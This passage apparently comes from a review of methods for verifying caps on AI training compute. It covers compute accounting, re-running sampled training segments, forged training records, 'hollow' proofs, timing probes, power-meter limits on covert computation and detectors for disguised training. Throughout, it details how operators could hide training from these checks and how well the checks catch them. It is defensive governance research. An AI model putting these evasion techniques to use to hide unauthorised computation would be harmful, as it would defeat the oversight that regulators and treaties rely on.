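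One solution in Baker and colleagues is to ignore the operations the chips repeated, and credit a declared job only with the time an efficient operator would have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at its 16-bit peak. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, a job of 10^25 FLOP should take 5.6 million chip-hours. An honest operator who achieved only 35% would have used 8 million and couldn't explain the extra 2.4 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumed 35% instead, an operator who secretly achieved 50% would have 2.4 million chip-hours to spare, enough for another 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

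The assumed utilisation therefore has to be close to the best anyone can achieve, which is hard to establish. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software, although about 50% is common in training. They suggest that the verifier could help less efficient operators reach the assumed level, perhaps with compensation. A government might object to helping a rival in this way, since it would amount to transferring technology.

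The account also has to exclude duplicates. An operator with two clusters could otherwise submit one training run to explain the time on both, or submit two slightly different versions of the same run. Accelerators can also run work unrelated to AI, such as physics simulations, and this work needs its own checks. The verifier could re-run part of a simulation, or the operator could move such work to ordinary processors.

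### Re-running a sample of the work

A power meter can show that a cluster was busy, but it can't confirm that the cluster ran the declared job, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The most direct way to check is to rerun part of the declared job.

The idea goes back to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 so that developers could show they had really trained a model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit made it part of a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. According to Ansari, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights (its parameters) during training, with a record of which data the model saw. The check then works as follows:

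1. The operator hands over hashes of the snapshots and the data record as training proceeds, so that it can't rewrite them later.
2. After training, the verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random.
3. A cluster that both sides trust loads the earlier snapshot of each pair and continues training with the declared code, settings and data.
4. The verifier compares the result with the later snapshot. If they are close enough, that segment of the log stands.

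The same method works for inference. The verifier picks a random sample of requests, runs the declared model on them and compares the answers.

The check accepts results that are "close enough" because repeating the same computation can give slightly different results even when nobody cheats. Chips round as they add, so the total depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs and between chip models. Baker and colleagues think operators can remove this variation with little overhead for inference. For training, they cite experiments in which the random variation was small compared with the differences that cheating produced. The trusted cluster may still need the same type of chip as the operator's.

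### How many checks are enough

The arithmetic is the same as for dissecting sample chips. If a share f of the log is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1% of entries false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of the log that is false | Chance that 300 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
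| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Three hundred checks work about as well on a log of a million entries as on one of ten thousand. But the formula ignores the size of the job behind each entry, and an operator could hide an entire training run in a single entry. In a log of 10,000 entries, 300 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding it. The verifier should instead pick chip-hours at random and check the jobs they belong to, so that large jobs are more likely to be checked.

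Counted that way, the number of checks needed to find a hidden run on the cluster of 100,000 H100s equals the number of chips inspectors would have to dissect to find the altered ones behind it. For a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, that is still about 3,700 checks, but this might be acceptable because re-running work, unlike dissecting chips, destroys nothing.

The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which entries the verifier will pick, and that the log is fixed before the verifier picks them. Without the hash chain, the operator could wait for the verifier's choice and then repair those entries.

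Another assumption is that a check always recognises a false entry. If it succeeds only half the time, and 1% of entries are false, the chance that 300 checks catch at least one falls from 95% to 78%, and the verifier needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%. Checks can also wrongly flag honest work. If this happens 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that 300 checks will wrongly accuse an honest operator at least once. A single mismatch should therefore lead to further investigation before anyone imposes a penalty.

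The computation needed for this check depends on how many segments the snapshots divide the training run into. If a run of 10^26 FLOP has 1,000 segments, re-running 300 of them takes 30% of the original computation. With 100,000 segments, re-running 300 takes only 0.3%, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could do in about nine days at 40% utilisation. But the operator would have to keep 100,000 snapshots. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, the weights would fill 200 petabytes, and continuing training from a snapshot usually requires more data than the weights alone.

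### Forged training records

Re-running a segment shows that the declared code and data lead from one snapshot to the next, but not that the operator trained the model that way. Baker and colleagues, following Choi and others, call the first property faithfulness and the second uniqueness. Uniqueness means that nobody could feasibly produce the record except by doing the declared work.

Researchers have found several ways to forge a record that re-running alone might not expose. The operator can choose data or starting weights that produce a particular result, or join records of separate jobs so that they look like one long run. A joined record may be wrong only at the joins. If one segment in 100,000 is false, 300 random checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it, so tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment are more useful here than a careful test on a few. For example,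 the verifier could look for sudden jumps in the weights.

Choi and colleagues propose further tests, which have some support from their experiments. One requires random starting weights and a random order of training data that the operator can show it didn't choose. The random order prevents forgeries that rely on carefully ordered data. Another test checks whether each snapshot has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on most recently, as a genuine snapshot would have.

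These tests make forgery harder, but Baker and colleagues describe them as heuristics that have had only limited testing, so someone may still find a forgery that passes all of them. The random-order rule also doesn't fit reinforcement learning, because the training data doesn't exist beforehand. The verifier would have to examine how the operator generated it.

The operator could also declare deceptive code. The program might load results that the operator prepared earlier instead of training a model, and re-running it would then reproduce those results perfectly. The verifier therefore has to inspect the code or supply parts of it, such as the part that calculates how to change each weight. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop reliable tests for deceptive code and data.

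Compute accounting also limits forgery, because a convincing forgery may itself take a lot of computing, which the operator would have to hide too. But the accounting relies on re-running to confirm the declared jobs, so an operator who can defeat either check weakens the other.

### When a valid proof doesn't show the work

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In principle, an operator could use one to prove that an answer came from a declared model, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to re-run the model. Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for large training runs, according to Ansari.

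Proofs are closer to practical use for inference. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites a system that produces a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and another that takes about 25 seconds for the much smaller GPT-2. Proving every answer from a busy chatbot would take too long at that speed, but the operator could prove a random sample afterwards. At 15 minutes each, 300 proofs would take about three days.

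However, Gong and colleagues found that an operator can declare a large model, do only the computing that a much smaller "hollow" one needs, and still produce valid proofs. The proofs are mathematically sound, but they establish only that an answer is correct for the declared model and its secret weights, not how much computing the operator did to get it.

Gong and colleagues focus mainly on companies that charge customers for a larger model than they run. Under a compute cap, an operator could use the same gap to make an inference service that needs little compute appear to account for chip-hours the operator had used for training. The finding applies when the operator chooses the weights and keeps them private, as most leading developers do. A regulator that accepted such proofs would still need to measure the computation separately.

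Re-running a job has a similar weakness, since an operator can overstate how much compute it needs by adding unnecessary calculations. Baker and colleagues think this would be the hardest kind of overstatement to detect. They suggest inspecting the code for such calculations and requiring the operator to reproduce intermediate results as well as final answers.

### Testing a chip without trusting its counters

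A verifier can also test what a chip is doing at a given moment by giving it a task and timing the reply. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) designed four such tests for cases where the verifier trusts neither the chip's counters nor its host machine.

| Probe | What the chip has to do | What a slow reply may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Search puzzle | Try many inputs until one gives a suitable hash | Other work is using the chip's processors or memory |
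| Sequential puzzle | Do a long series of steps that it can't do in parallel | Other work is using the general-purpose circuits |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Other work is using the circuits that do most AI arithmetic |
| Memory test | Hash a large block of random data that it should be holding | The data has moved out of the chip's own memory |

The researchers ran the search and sequential puzzles on Nvidia's T4, an older, smaller chip, and the other two on an H100. Running a language model at the same time slowed the puzzles, and larger models generally slowed them more. But to follow a chip's use over time, the verifier has to keep setting puzzles, which uses extra power and slows legitimate work.

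The memory test uses much less power. The verifier places 60 gigabytes of random data in the H100's memory and asks about it at unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart. When the researchers moved the data to the host computer's memory, the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer, enough to easily tell the two cases apart. Running a 72-billion-parameter model, which was too large for the chip's memory, pushed out part of the data and also caused a visible delay.

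This test would be most useful for chips that an operator has declared idle. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the test data would leave only 20 of them for a hidden job. The test would work less well on a busy chip, because a declared training run would normally need most of that memory. A hidden job spread across many chips might also fit into the memory left on each one.

The probes provide evidence of activity, but Monfared and colleagues stress that the probes don't prove that a particular job ran correctly. They also haven't set thresholds for suspicion or measured how often the probes would miss a hidden job or raise a false alarm. If 100,000 chips were each tested once a minute on average, they would send 144 million replies a day, and an error in one reply out of a million would still produce 144 false alarms a day.

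A timing probe can also help check whether the chip named in a log did the work. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measure small differences in how long each part of a chip takes to reach its memory. On one chip, the pattern barely changed over six hours at full load. The pattern also distinguished that chip from another without error. However, the two were different products, so the test doesn't show that the method can tell apart chips of the same model, which make up most of a training cluster. The researchers also distinguished three generations of chip by their memory layout. The host can refuse to run the probe, in which case the verifier learns only that it refused.

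### Finding work that the log leaves out

Undeclared jobs are the hardest problem for a verifier who starts from the log, because sampling the log can only test the jobs listed in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier independently hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving the data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs match that traffic. Traffic that no declared job explained would be grounds for suspicion.

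Storing hashes is far more practical than storing the traffic. Baker and colleagues estimate that copying all traffic through one monitoring point between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds. A 32-byte hash can represent a gigabyte of data, but the operator must then keep the data or be able to reproduce it.

A verifier could learn more by monitoring inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would copy random samples of the data passing between servers or chips. The verifier could compare these samples with the declared jobs, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Fitting the devices between individual chips would also be very difficult, because those connections carry about a terabyte a second and are often proprietary.

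None of these methods covers a data centre that the operator has kept secret. To find one, the verifier depends on a chip registry, intelligence work, or somebody who knows about the site and is willing to talk.

### Keeping code and weights secret

Operators have good reasons to withhold the records that a thorough check requires. Re-running a job requires the training code, data and weights, and anyone who copied the weights would have the finished model. Scher and Thiergart think that in a world that needed treaties on AI, this information could be among the most sensitive a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. They call needing access to the code a major downside of re-running. Inference samples may also contain customers' private requests.

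The main remedy is the neutral cluster in Shavit's scheme. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and secures the chips so the operator can't rig the results, and the operator controls what leaves the building so the verifier can't take the model. The operator's guards would check people for storage devices on the way out, and metal shielding could block radio signals. The cluster might report only whether each segment matched, so 300 checks would reveal 300 bits of information.

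Both sides would have to trust the equipment, though, and Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted computing centre "a tall order". In 2024 they estimated that operators could start keeping suitable training records within a year, but that re-running would need one to five years of development. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed trusted clusters as an unsolved problem.

A trusted execution environment could do the same job without a separate building, but it would have to withstand attacks by an operator with physical access, and current versions do this badly. The simplest alternative is for inspectors to read the code on the operator's premises. This needs no new technology, and an inspector could often tell a training program from an inference service. But the operator would have to trust the inspectors, and the inspectors would have to confirm that the code they read was the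 code that ran.

### Auditors and employees

A domestic regulator could give much of this work to outside auditors, preferably ones that it assigns at random and pays from a central fund, as in the Gujarat trial. An auditor bound by professional secrecy could compare bills, scheduler logs and hardware meter readings without publishing any of them.

By 2026, legislators had begun to write audit requirements for AI developers, for example in Illinois's SB 315. These requirements would help enforce a compute cap only if they gave auditors access to compute records and required them to test those records. It isn't clear whether any of them do. An auditor who only had to decide whether a company had followed its own safety plan would have little reason to open a scheduler log.

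Employees may know whether a log is false. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, according to Baker and colleagues, and some would notice if a cluster officially used to answer customers' questions was training a model. Even an employee who suspected nothing could tell an interviewer something that didn't match the log, such as how many chips a project had in March.

Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls. If everyone goes and every visit lasts the same amount of time, the employer can't tell who reported something. The verifier could also offer rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, with rewards of 10% to 30% of the fines their information helped impose. Operators would want limits on what employees may disclose, so they and the verifier could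 agree in advance that reports may describe a violation but may not include code or weights.

Researchers differ on how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective, and Rahman counts whistleblowing among the best measures against secret training across scattered sites. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

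The chance that someone reports a hidden training run depends heavily on how many people know about it. By the sampling formula, if 100 employees knew and each had an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. If the operator told only ten people, the chance would fall to 26%, and probably lower, because the operator would choose the ten it trusted most. The main advantage of a whistleblower programme is that a regulator could start one now, without waiting for new chips or a trusted cluster.

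## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

Much of the evidence about what a chip did comes from the chip itself or from records the operator keeps. A power meter on the supply cable depends on neither, and the verifier can own it. Arithmetic takes energy, so hidden work still draws power. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how tightly such a meter limits hidden work when the operator is trying to defeat it, and found that the limit is loose on the chip they tested.

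### A meter outside the chip

An external meter needs no new chip design, so a verifier could add one to a data centre full of older accelerators. The meter would still need seals and cameras. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors should look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

The verifier also has to decide where to measure. A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but their readings would include cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, and subtracting the power these use introduces errors. A meter between each chip and its power supply would be more precise, but might require altering servers and installing thousands of meters.

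Baker and colleagues suggest estimating computation from a meter reading by multiplying the energy used by the number of operations the chip performs per joule. They warn that the number of operations per joule depends on the workload, so the same reading might fit one amount of training or a different amount of inference.

### One reading, many amounts of work

Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple model of a chip's power:

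power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip draws without doing any arithmetic, including power lost to current leaking through its transistors. Energy per operation is usually measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each use one watt.

If the meter reads 280 watts and the overhead is 80 watts, the other 200 watts could power 100 trillion operations per second at 2 pJ each, or 200 trillion at 1 pJ each. The verifier can't distinguish these cases by watching the meter for longer, because the reading is the same in both.

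The energy used per operation varies, so the verifier can't calculate the number of operations just by dividing the metered energy by a fixed amount. A chip uses energy when its transistors switch on and off, and how much it uses depends on four things that the operator controls and the meter doesn't measure.

| Factor | Why it changes the energy per operation | Highest cost divided by lowest, on an A100 |
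|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | Zeros and repeated values switch fewer transistors | 1.88 |
| Where the data are stored | Fetching data from distant memory takes more energy | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate, not a measurement) |

The chip's clock speed affects the energy used per arithmetic operation only through the voltage. At a fixed voltage, a faster clock raises the power used for arithmetic and the number of operations per second in the same proportion. But chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, and that increases the energy per operation.

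The effect of the values is perhaps the most surprising, and other researchers have found it too, although its size varies. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100 and saw power vary by up to 67% depending on the numbers in them. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the chip also ran about 4% slower on the numbers that drew more power, so each operation took about 74% more energy. The same paper describes experiments by Gregersen and colleagues, who found changes of nearly 40% on an A100 and repeated some of their tests on three other GPU models, including the H100.

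### Two limits on hidden work

The exact amount of computation can't be determined from the meter's readings, so Kimpson and colleagues calculate the largest amount of covert compute consistent with them. They call this β (beta) and express it as a share of the chip's declared-format capacity, which is the number of operations the chip could perform in the period at its published peak speed in the number format the operator declared. If β is 0.2, the operator could have hidden work equal to at most a fifth of that capacity.

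The first limit comes from energy. A verifier has to accept any reading that an honest run of the declared work could produce, including one in which every operation took as much energy as possible. If the operator does the same work more cheaply, the difference can pay for covert operations without raising an alarm. Only a high reading is suspicious, because hidden work always adds energy. In symbols,

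energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + overhead slack / (r_hidden × capacity)

Here h is the declared work as a share of capacity, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per covert operation. The overhead slack is the verifier's uncertainty about the total overhead energy over the whole period.

The second limit comes from time, because covert work must also fit on the chip. Declared work that fills a share h of capacity takes at least that share of the period, so

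time limit = (1 − h) × γ

where γ (gamma) is the peak speed of the covert format divided by that of the declared one. On an A100, γ is 2 if the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the covert work uses 8-bit integers. The smaller of the two limits is β.

For example, take a chip that could perform 10^20 operations in the period, roughly what an A100 can do in four days at its 16-bit peak. The operator declares half that many, at 0.6 to 1.0 pJ each. Covert operations take 0.4 pJ each, and there is no overhead slack.

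An honest run of the declared 5 × 10^19 operations could use anywhere from 30 megajoules (at 0.6 pJ per operation) to 50 megajoules (at 1.0 pJ). The 20-megajoule difference could power 5 × 10^19 covert operations at 0.4 pJ each, which is half the chip's capacity, so the energy limit is 0.5. The time limit is also 0.5 if the covert work uses the declared format, or 1.0 if it uses a format that runs twice as fast. In both cases β is 0.5.

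The next table keeps these energy figures and assumes the faster covert format, but changes how much work the operator declares.

| Declared share of capacity | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Declaring more work gives the operator more energy use in which to hide undeclared computation, but leaves less free time on the chip to run it. The operator decides how much to declare, so a verifier who wants a guarantee has to use the highest β in the last column, 0.67.

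### Measurements on the A100

Kimpson and colleagues ran three main experiments on one Nvidia A100 to get real values for these formulas. In the first, they multiplied matrices of a fixed size in 60 combinations of number format, data values and storage. Because the size was fixed, they knew the exact number of operations. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit numbers chosen to switch as many transistors as possible. Within the 16-bit format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

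The second experiment measured the overhead. With no work running, the chip drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending partly on how recently it had been busy. Allowing for a 5% meter error in each direction, the researchers put the uncertainty at 41.2 watts.

The third experiment measured how much the total energy rose as increasing amounts of extra work were added to a fixed job in a ten-second period. Each extra 8-bit operation took 0.53 pJ, or 0.51 pJ at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. Dividing the chip's total energy by its total operations would have given a higher figure, because it would have included overhead that the chip draws even without the covert work. That higher figure would have understated how much computation an operator could hide.

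Together, these figures give a worst-case β of 1.16, which occurs when the operator declares 42% of the chip's capacity. β can be more than 1 because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations, while the covert work uses 8-bit integers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The declared work leaves 58% of the period free, which is enough time for covert operations equal to 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. If the covert work also had to use 16-bit numbers, β would be 0.66.

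The worst case is close to normal use. An honest cluster training at 40% utilisation declares about 40% of its capacity, so an operator could reach the worst case without declaring anything unusual.

The figure of 1.16 assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the covert work all run as efficiently as possible at once, and the researchers don't claim that a real chip can do this. It also uses Nvidia's published peak speeds. With the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, β would be 0.91.

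They therefore tested how much an operator could actually hide. On another A100, they compared honest runs with runs that did the same declared work plus covert work and used almost the same total energy. The largest covert load that passed the meter's test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, when the declared work used 21.6%. The formula gives a limit of 0.72 for that declared share. The true worst-case value for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, provided the verifier can confirm the declared number format.

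In the experiments, ordinary data took nearly as much energy per operation as the most energy-intensive data. To hide this much computation, an operator would therefore have to run the declared job on data that takes unusually little energy to process, and that job would probably be of little use to the operator.

The covert operations in the test also used very little energy, at 0.54 pJ each. When the researchers ran a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, on real text, each operation used at least 2.5 pJ. At 2.5 pJ per operation, the same amount of energy would cover hidden operations using only about 0.09 of the chip's capacity, instead of 0.41. So the test proves that the meter can miss a large number of operations, but not that it would miss an equally large amount of useful AI work.

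Some of the laboratory conditions favoured the verifier. The researchers couldn't control the chip's clock, which stayed within about 3% of one speed during the main measurements. An operator who could change the clock, and with it the voltage, might widen the range of energy per operation and push β above 1.16. The time limit would still keep β from exceeding 2 in this example.

The energy readings also came from the A100's own counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating. A real verifier would use an external meter, which would also record power supply losses and some of the energy used for cooling.

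### What would tighten the limit

Kimpson and colleagues then ask how much β would fall if the verifier knew more, or could assume more about the covert work. Each row of the table also assumes the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition added | What changes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | Energy per declared operation is between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
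| The verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed and where its data were stored | The width of that range falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Covert work takes at least as much energy as the Pythia layer | The lowest energy per covert operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip has been in use throughout the period | The overhead uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

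Re-running the declared work makes the largest difference. It shows how much energy the work needs, so the operator can no longer pass off a low-energy job as a high-energy one. But the 0.05 pJ difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's is an assumption. Three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2% to 3%, which supports the assumption for identical chips. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, as it might be between chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54.

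Re-running also achieves little unless the verifier knows the operator's clock speed. Without it, the voltage is uncertain too, and β stays at about 1. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed message, the data centre could fix the speed, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up from the chip's radio emissions. According to the researchers, none of these methods is ready for use, so the 0.34 and everything below it describe what a future verifier might achieve.

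The third condition is an assumption about the operator's aims, and the verifier can't confirm it by measurement. Ignoring multiplication by zero is sensible, since an operator has no reason to hide it. But the 2.53 pJ figure comes from two versions of one layer, which the researchers ran without training it, and they don't claim that all useful work takes that much energy. If an operator found useful work that took as little as 0.51 pJ, β would be 0.28 even with the other conditions in place.

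β is lower if we assume that a developer secretly training a leading model would use 16-bit numbers. It falls from 1.16 to 0.66 with only the format check, and from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work. The researchers argue that 8-bit integers are impractical for training such a model. This argument is weaker for newer chips such as the H100, which also offer 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

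Most of the final 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. If a trusted sensor measured the overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

All these results assume that nobody has interfered with the meter and that the declared work ran. If the operator skipped the declared job, the covert work could use all of that job's energy and time, and β would no longer be a limit.

### From one chip to a cap on a cluster

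Even a small β amounts to a lot of computation on a large cluster. At its 16-bit peak, the cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier examples could perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up only 3.2% of its capacity. To rule out such a run, β would have to be below 0.032.

Nobody appears to have measured β for the H100, so the next table assumes that the A100's values apply to it and add up across chips.

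| β | Hidden operations a year that the meters could not rule out, for 100,000 H100s | Largest cluster for which the meters could rule out 10^26 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 3.6 × 10^27 | About 2,800 chips |
| 0.34 | 1.1 × 10^27 | About 9,400 chips |
| 0.059 | 1.8 × 10^26 | About 54,000 chips |

Even under the strictest conditions, an operator could hide almost two training runs of 10^26 FLOP from the meters. To enforce the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI treaty, β would have to be about 0.0003, far below any value in the analysis. Metering for longer doesn't help, because the amount of computation an operator could hide grows with the length of the period.

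Simply adding across chips may also be too optimistic. Kimpson and colleagues offer no limit for a whole facility, because an operator can choose how to divide the declared work among its chips, and they don't yet know how much computation that could help it hide. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, one server's reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator that ran 200 operations of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second could claim 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only combinations that an efficient operator would choose, which would rule out this claim.

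A cap stated in FLOP also has to define which operations count. Power depends on everything the chip executes, including the repeated calculations in Scher and Thiergart's example, so an honest run like theirs would look too large to the verifier. The β of 1.16 comes entirely from covert integer operations, which a cap on floating-point work alone would miss. President Biden's order avoided this problem by counting both integer and floating-point operations.

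Total energy also leaves out how power rose and fell over time. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses that pattern to look for undeclared work, but recognising a kind of work is different from counting its operations.

A power meter is much better at showing whether a chip was busy. Even the least power-intensive arithmetic in the A100 experiments drew roughly 240 watts at full speed, while an idle chip drew at most 96. If an operator declares a chip idle, there is no declared work to mask covert work, and only the uncertainty about the overhead remains. If covert work used as much energy per operation as the Pythia layer, that uncertainty could hide work equal to about 5% of the chip's capacity. The verifier would not need to re-run anything or know the clock speed to set this limit.

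Baker and colleagues suggest using electricity meters on each server's supply to count chip-hours. If the regulator deducted each busy hour from the operator's allowance as though the chips had run at their full rated speed, the operator would gain nothing by hiding extra work in that hour, because the deduction would already cover everything the chips could do.

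## Recognising training from power and current

Kimpson and colleagues found that a chip's total energy use puts only a loose limit on hidden computation. Moment-to-moment changes in its power draw are better evidence of the kind of work it is doing, because training and inference load a chip differently.

A cap that exempts inference requires a way to distinguish it from training, since an operator could log a training run as inference. Re-running the declared jobs could expose the false entry, but that requires the operator's code and weights. A sensor that recognised training from power and current would work without them.

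### Why training has a rhythm

A training run repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. The chips carry out the forward and backward passes at high power, then exchange results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. They do little arithmetic during the exchange, so their power falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle by Ko and Zhu, in which an iteration takes about a second, arithmetic fills 55% to 80% of that time, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. All the chips in a run go through the cycle together, so their power swings add up and reach the building's supply cable.

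Inference lacks this steady rhythm because the server adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step, which changes the amount of work. Each new prompt causes a short burst of heavy arithmetic while the chip processes it, a stage called prefill. Generating the answer, called decode, depends more on the speed of the chip's memory.

Training is visible in the power draw of even a single chip, which exchanges no results with other chips. After the backward pass, the optimiser update changes the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle and power dips briefly. Inference has neither a backward pass nor an update, so it uses only about a third as much energy per token as training. An operator can spread training's extra energy use over time, but can't avoid it without training less.

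In April 2026 Ansari reported that classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort data) had recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only in clouds where nobody was trying to hide the training. Nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against disguised training or published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. Four studies between June and November began to fill these gaps.

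### Counters on the chip

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected the readings once a second, which doesn't slow the chip and reveals nothing about the model's weights or data. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine kinds of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and trained a classifier to distinguish training from everything else.

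The classifier was 98.2% accurate with 30 seconds of readings. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. These figures cover nearly all the jobs, including disguised ones, so when the classifier was tested on a disguised job, it had usually been trained on others with the same disguise.

A false-alarm rate of 3% is high for a large cluster. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 chips are secretly training and the rest are running inference. In any 30 seconds, the classifier would flag about 990 of the 1,000 and about 3,000 of the others, so three out of four alarms would be false. The verifier could wait for repeated alarms from the same chip, which works if the errors are random, but not if some inference job always looks like training.

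Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and training the classifier to recognise them. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught that disguise every time. Disguises left out of its training data are a better test, since a real operator would not supply examples, and on these it averaged 92.2%. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises, which came from the last round, when the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier. Evasion didn't require that access, though, since the classifier caught one much simpler disguise only 59% of the time.

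The classifier did better on training spread over several chips, which is how developers train large models. It caught at least 99.6% of such training, even with unfamiliar disguises. However, the experiments used at most eight chips in one machine and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. The evader also worked only with standard AI software and didn't try to rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chip.

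An operator who controls the machine could also forge the readings or replay old ones, so the method needs counters that the operator can't alter. Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power readings on a desktop computer with those of a cheap plug meter. Some disguises kept the computer's ordinary processor so busy that the rest of the machine drew 180 to 230 watts, up from 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work. This increase showed up on the plug meter but not in the chip's counters.

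### A probe on the supply cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the cables that supply one H200 instead of using the chip's counters. The coil responds to the magnetic field of the current, so an operator can't change its readings just by tampering with the software.

They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. The recordings covered training and inference with 17 open models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 states unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models left out of its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so a much cheaper sensor might do nearly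 as well.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four disguises that slowed training by 28% to 69%. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. In these tests, it detected at least 99% of the training hidden by each of three disguises, but only 48% to 88% of the training hidden by the hardest one to detect.

An extra rule that looks for the dip during the optimiser update raised that to at least 98%. The researchers set this rule to cause no false alarms on their honest recordings. On honest recordings they had held back, it raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points in one version of the classifier and 2.5 in another.

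Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that training is much harder to disguise from their probe than from on-chip telemetry. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different hardware and different versions of the disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp also describe Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% as the average against unfamiliar disguises, but the correct figure is 92.2%.

The disguise that was hardest to detect in both studies can change only a small share of a model's parameters. It might hide adapting an existing model, but an operator couldn't easily use it to train a leading model from scratch, so the other disguises matter more for a cap aimed at very large training runs.

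### Comparing the current with declared work

A verifier does not need to anticipate disguises if it checks whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. Kimpson tested this on one H200, with a similar coil and 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned only from recordings of the declared work (prefill, decode and idling), then flagged anything that looked different.

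The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden by five kinds of disguise. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode and 0.1% of idle time. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows were flagged. The monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

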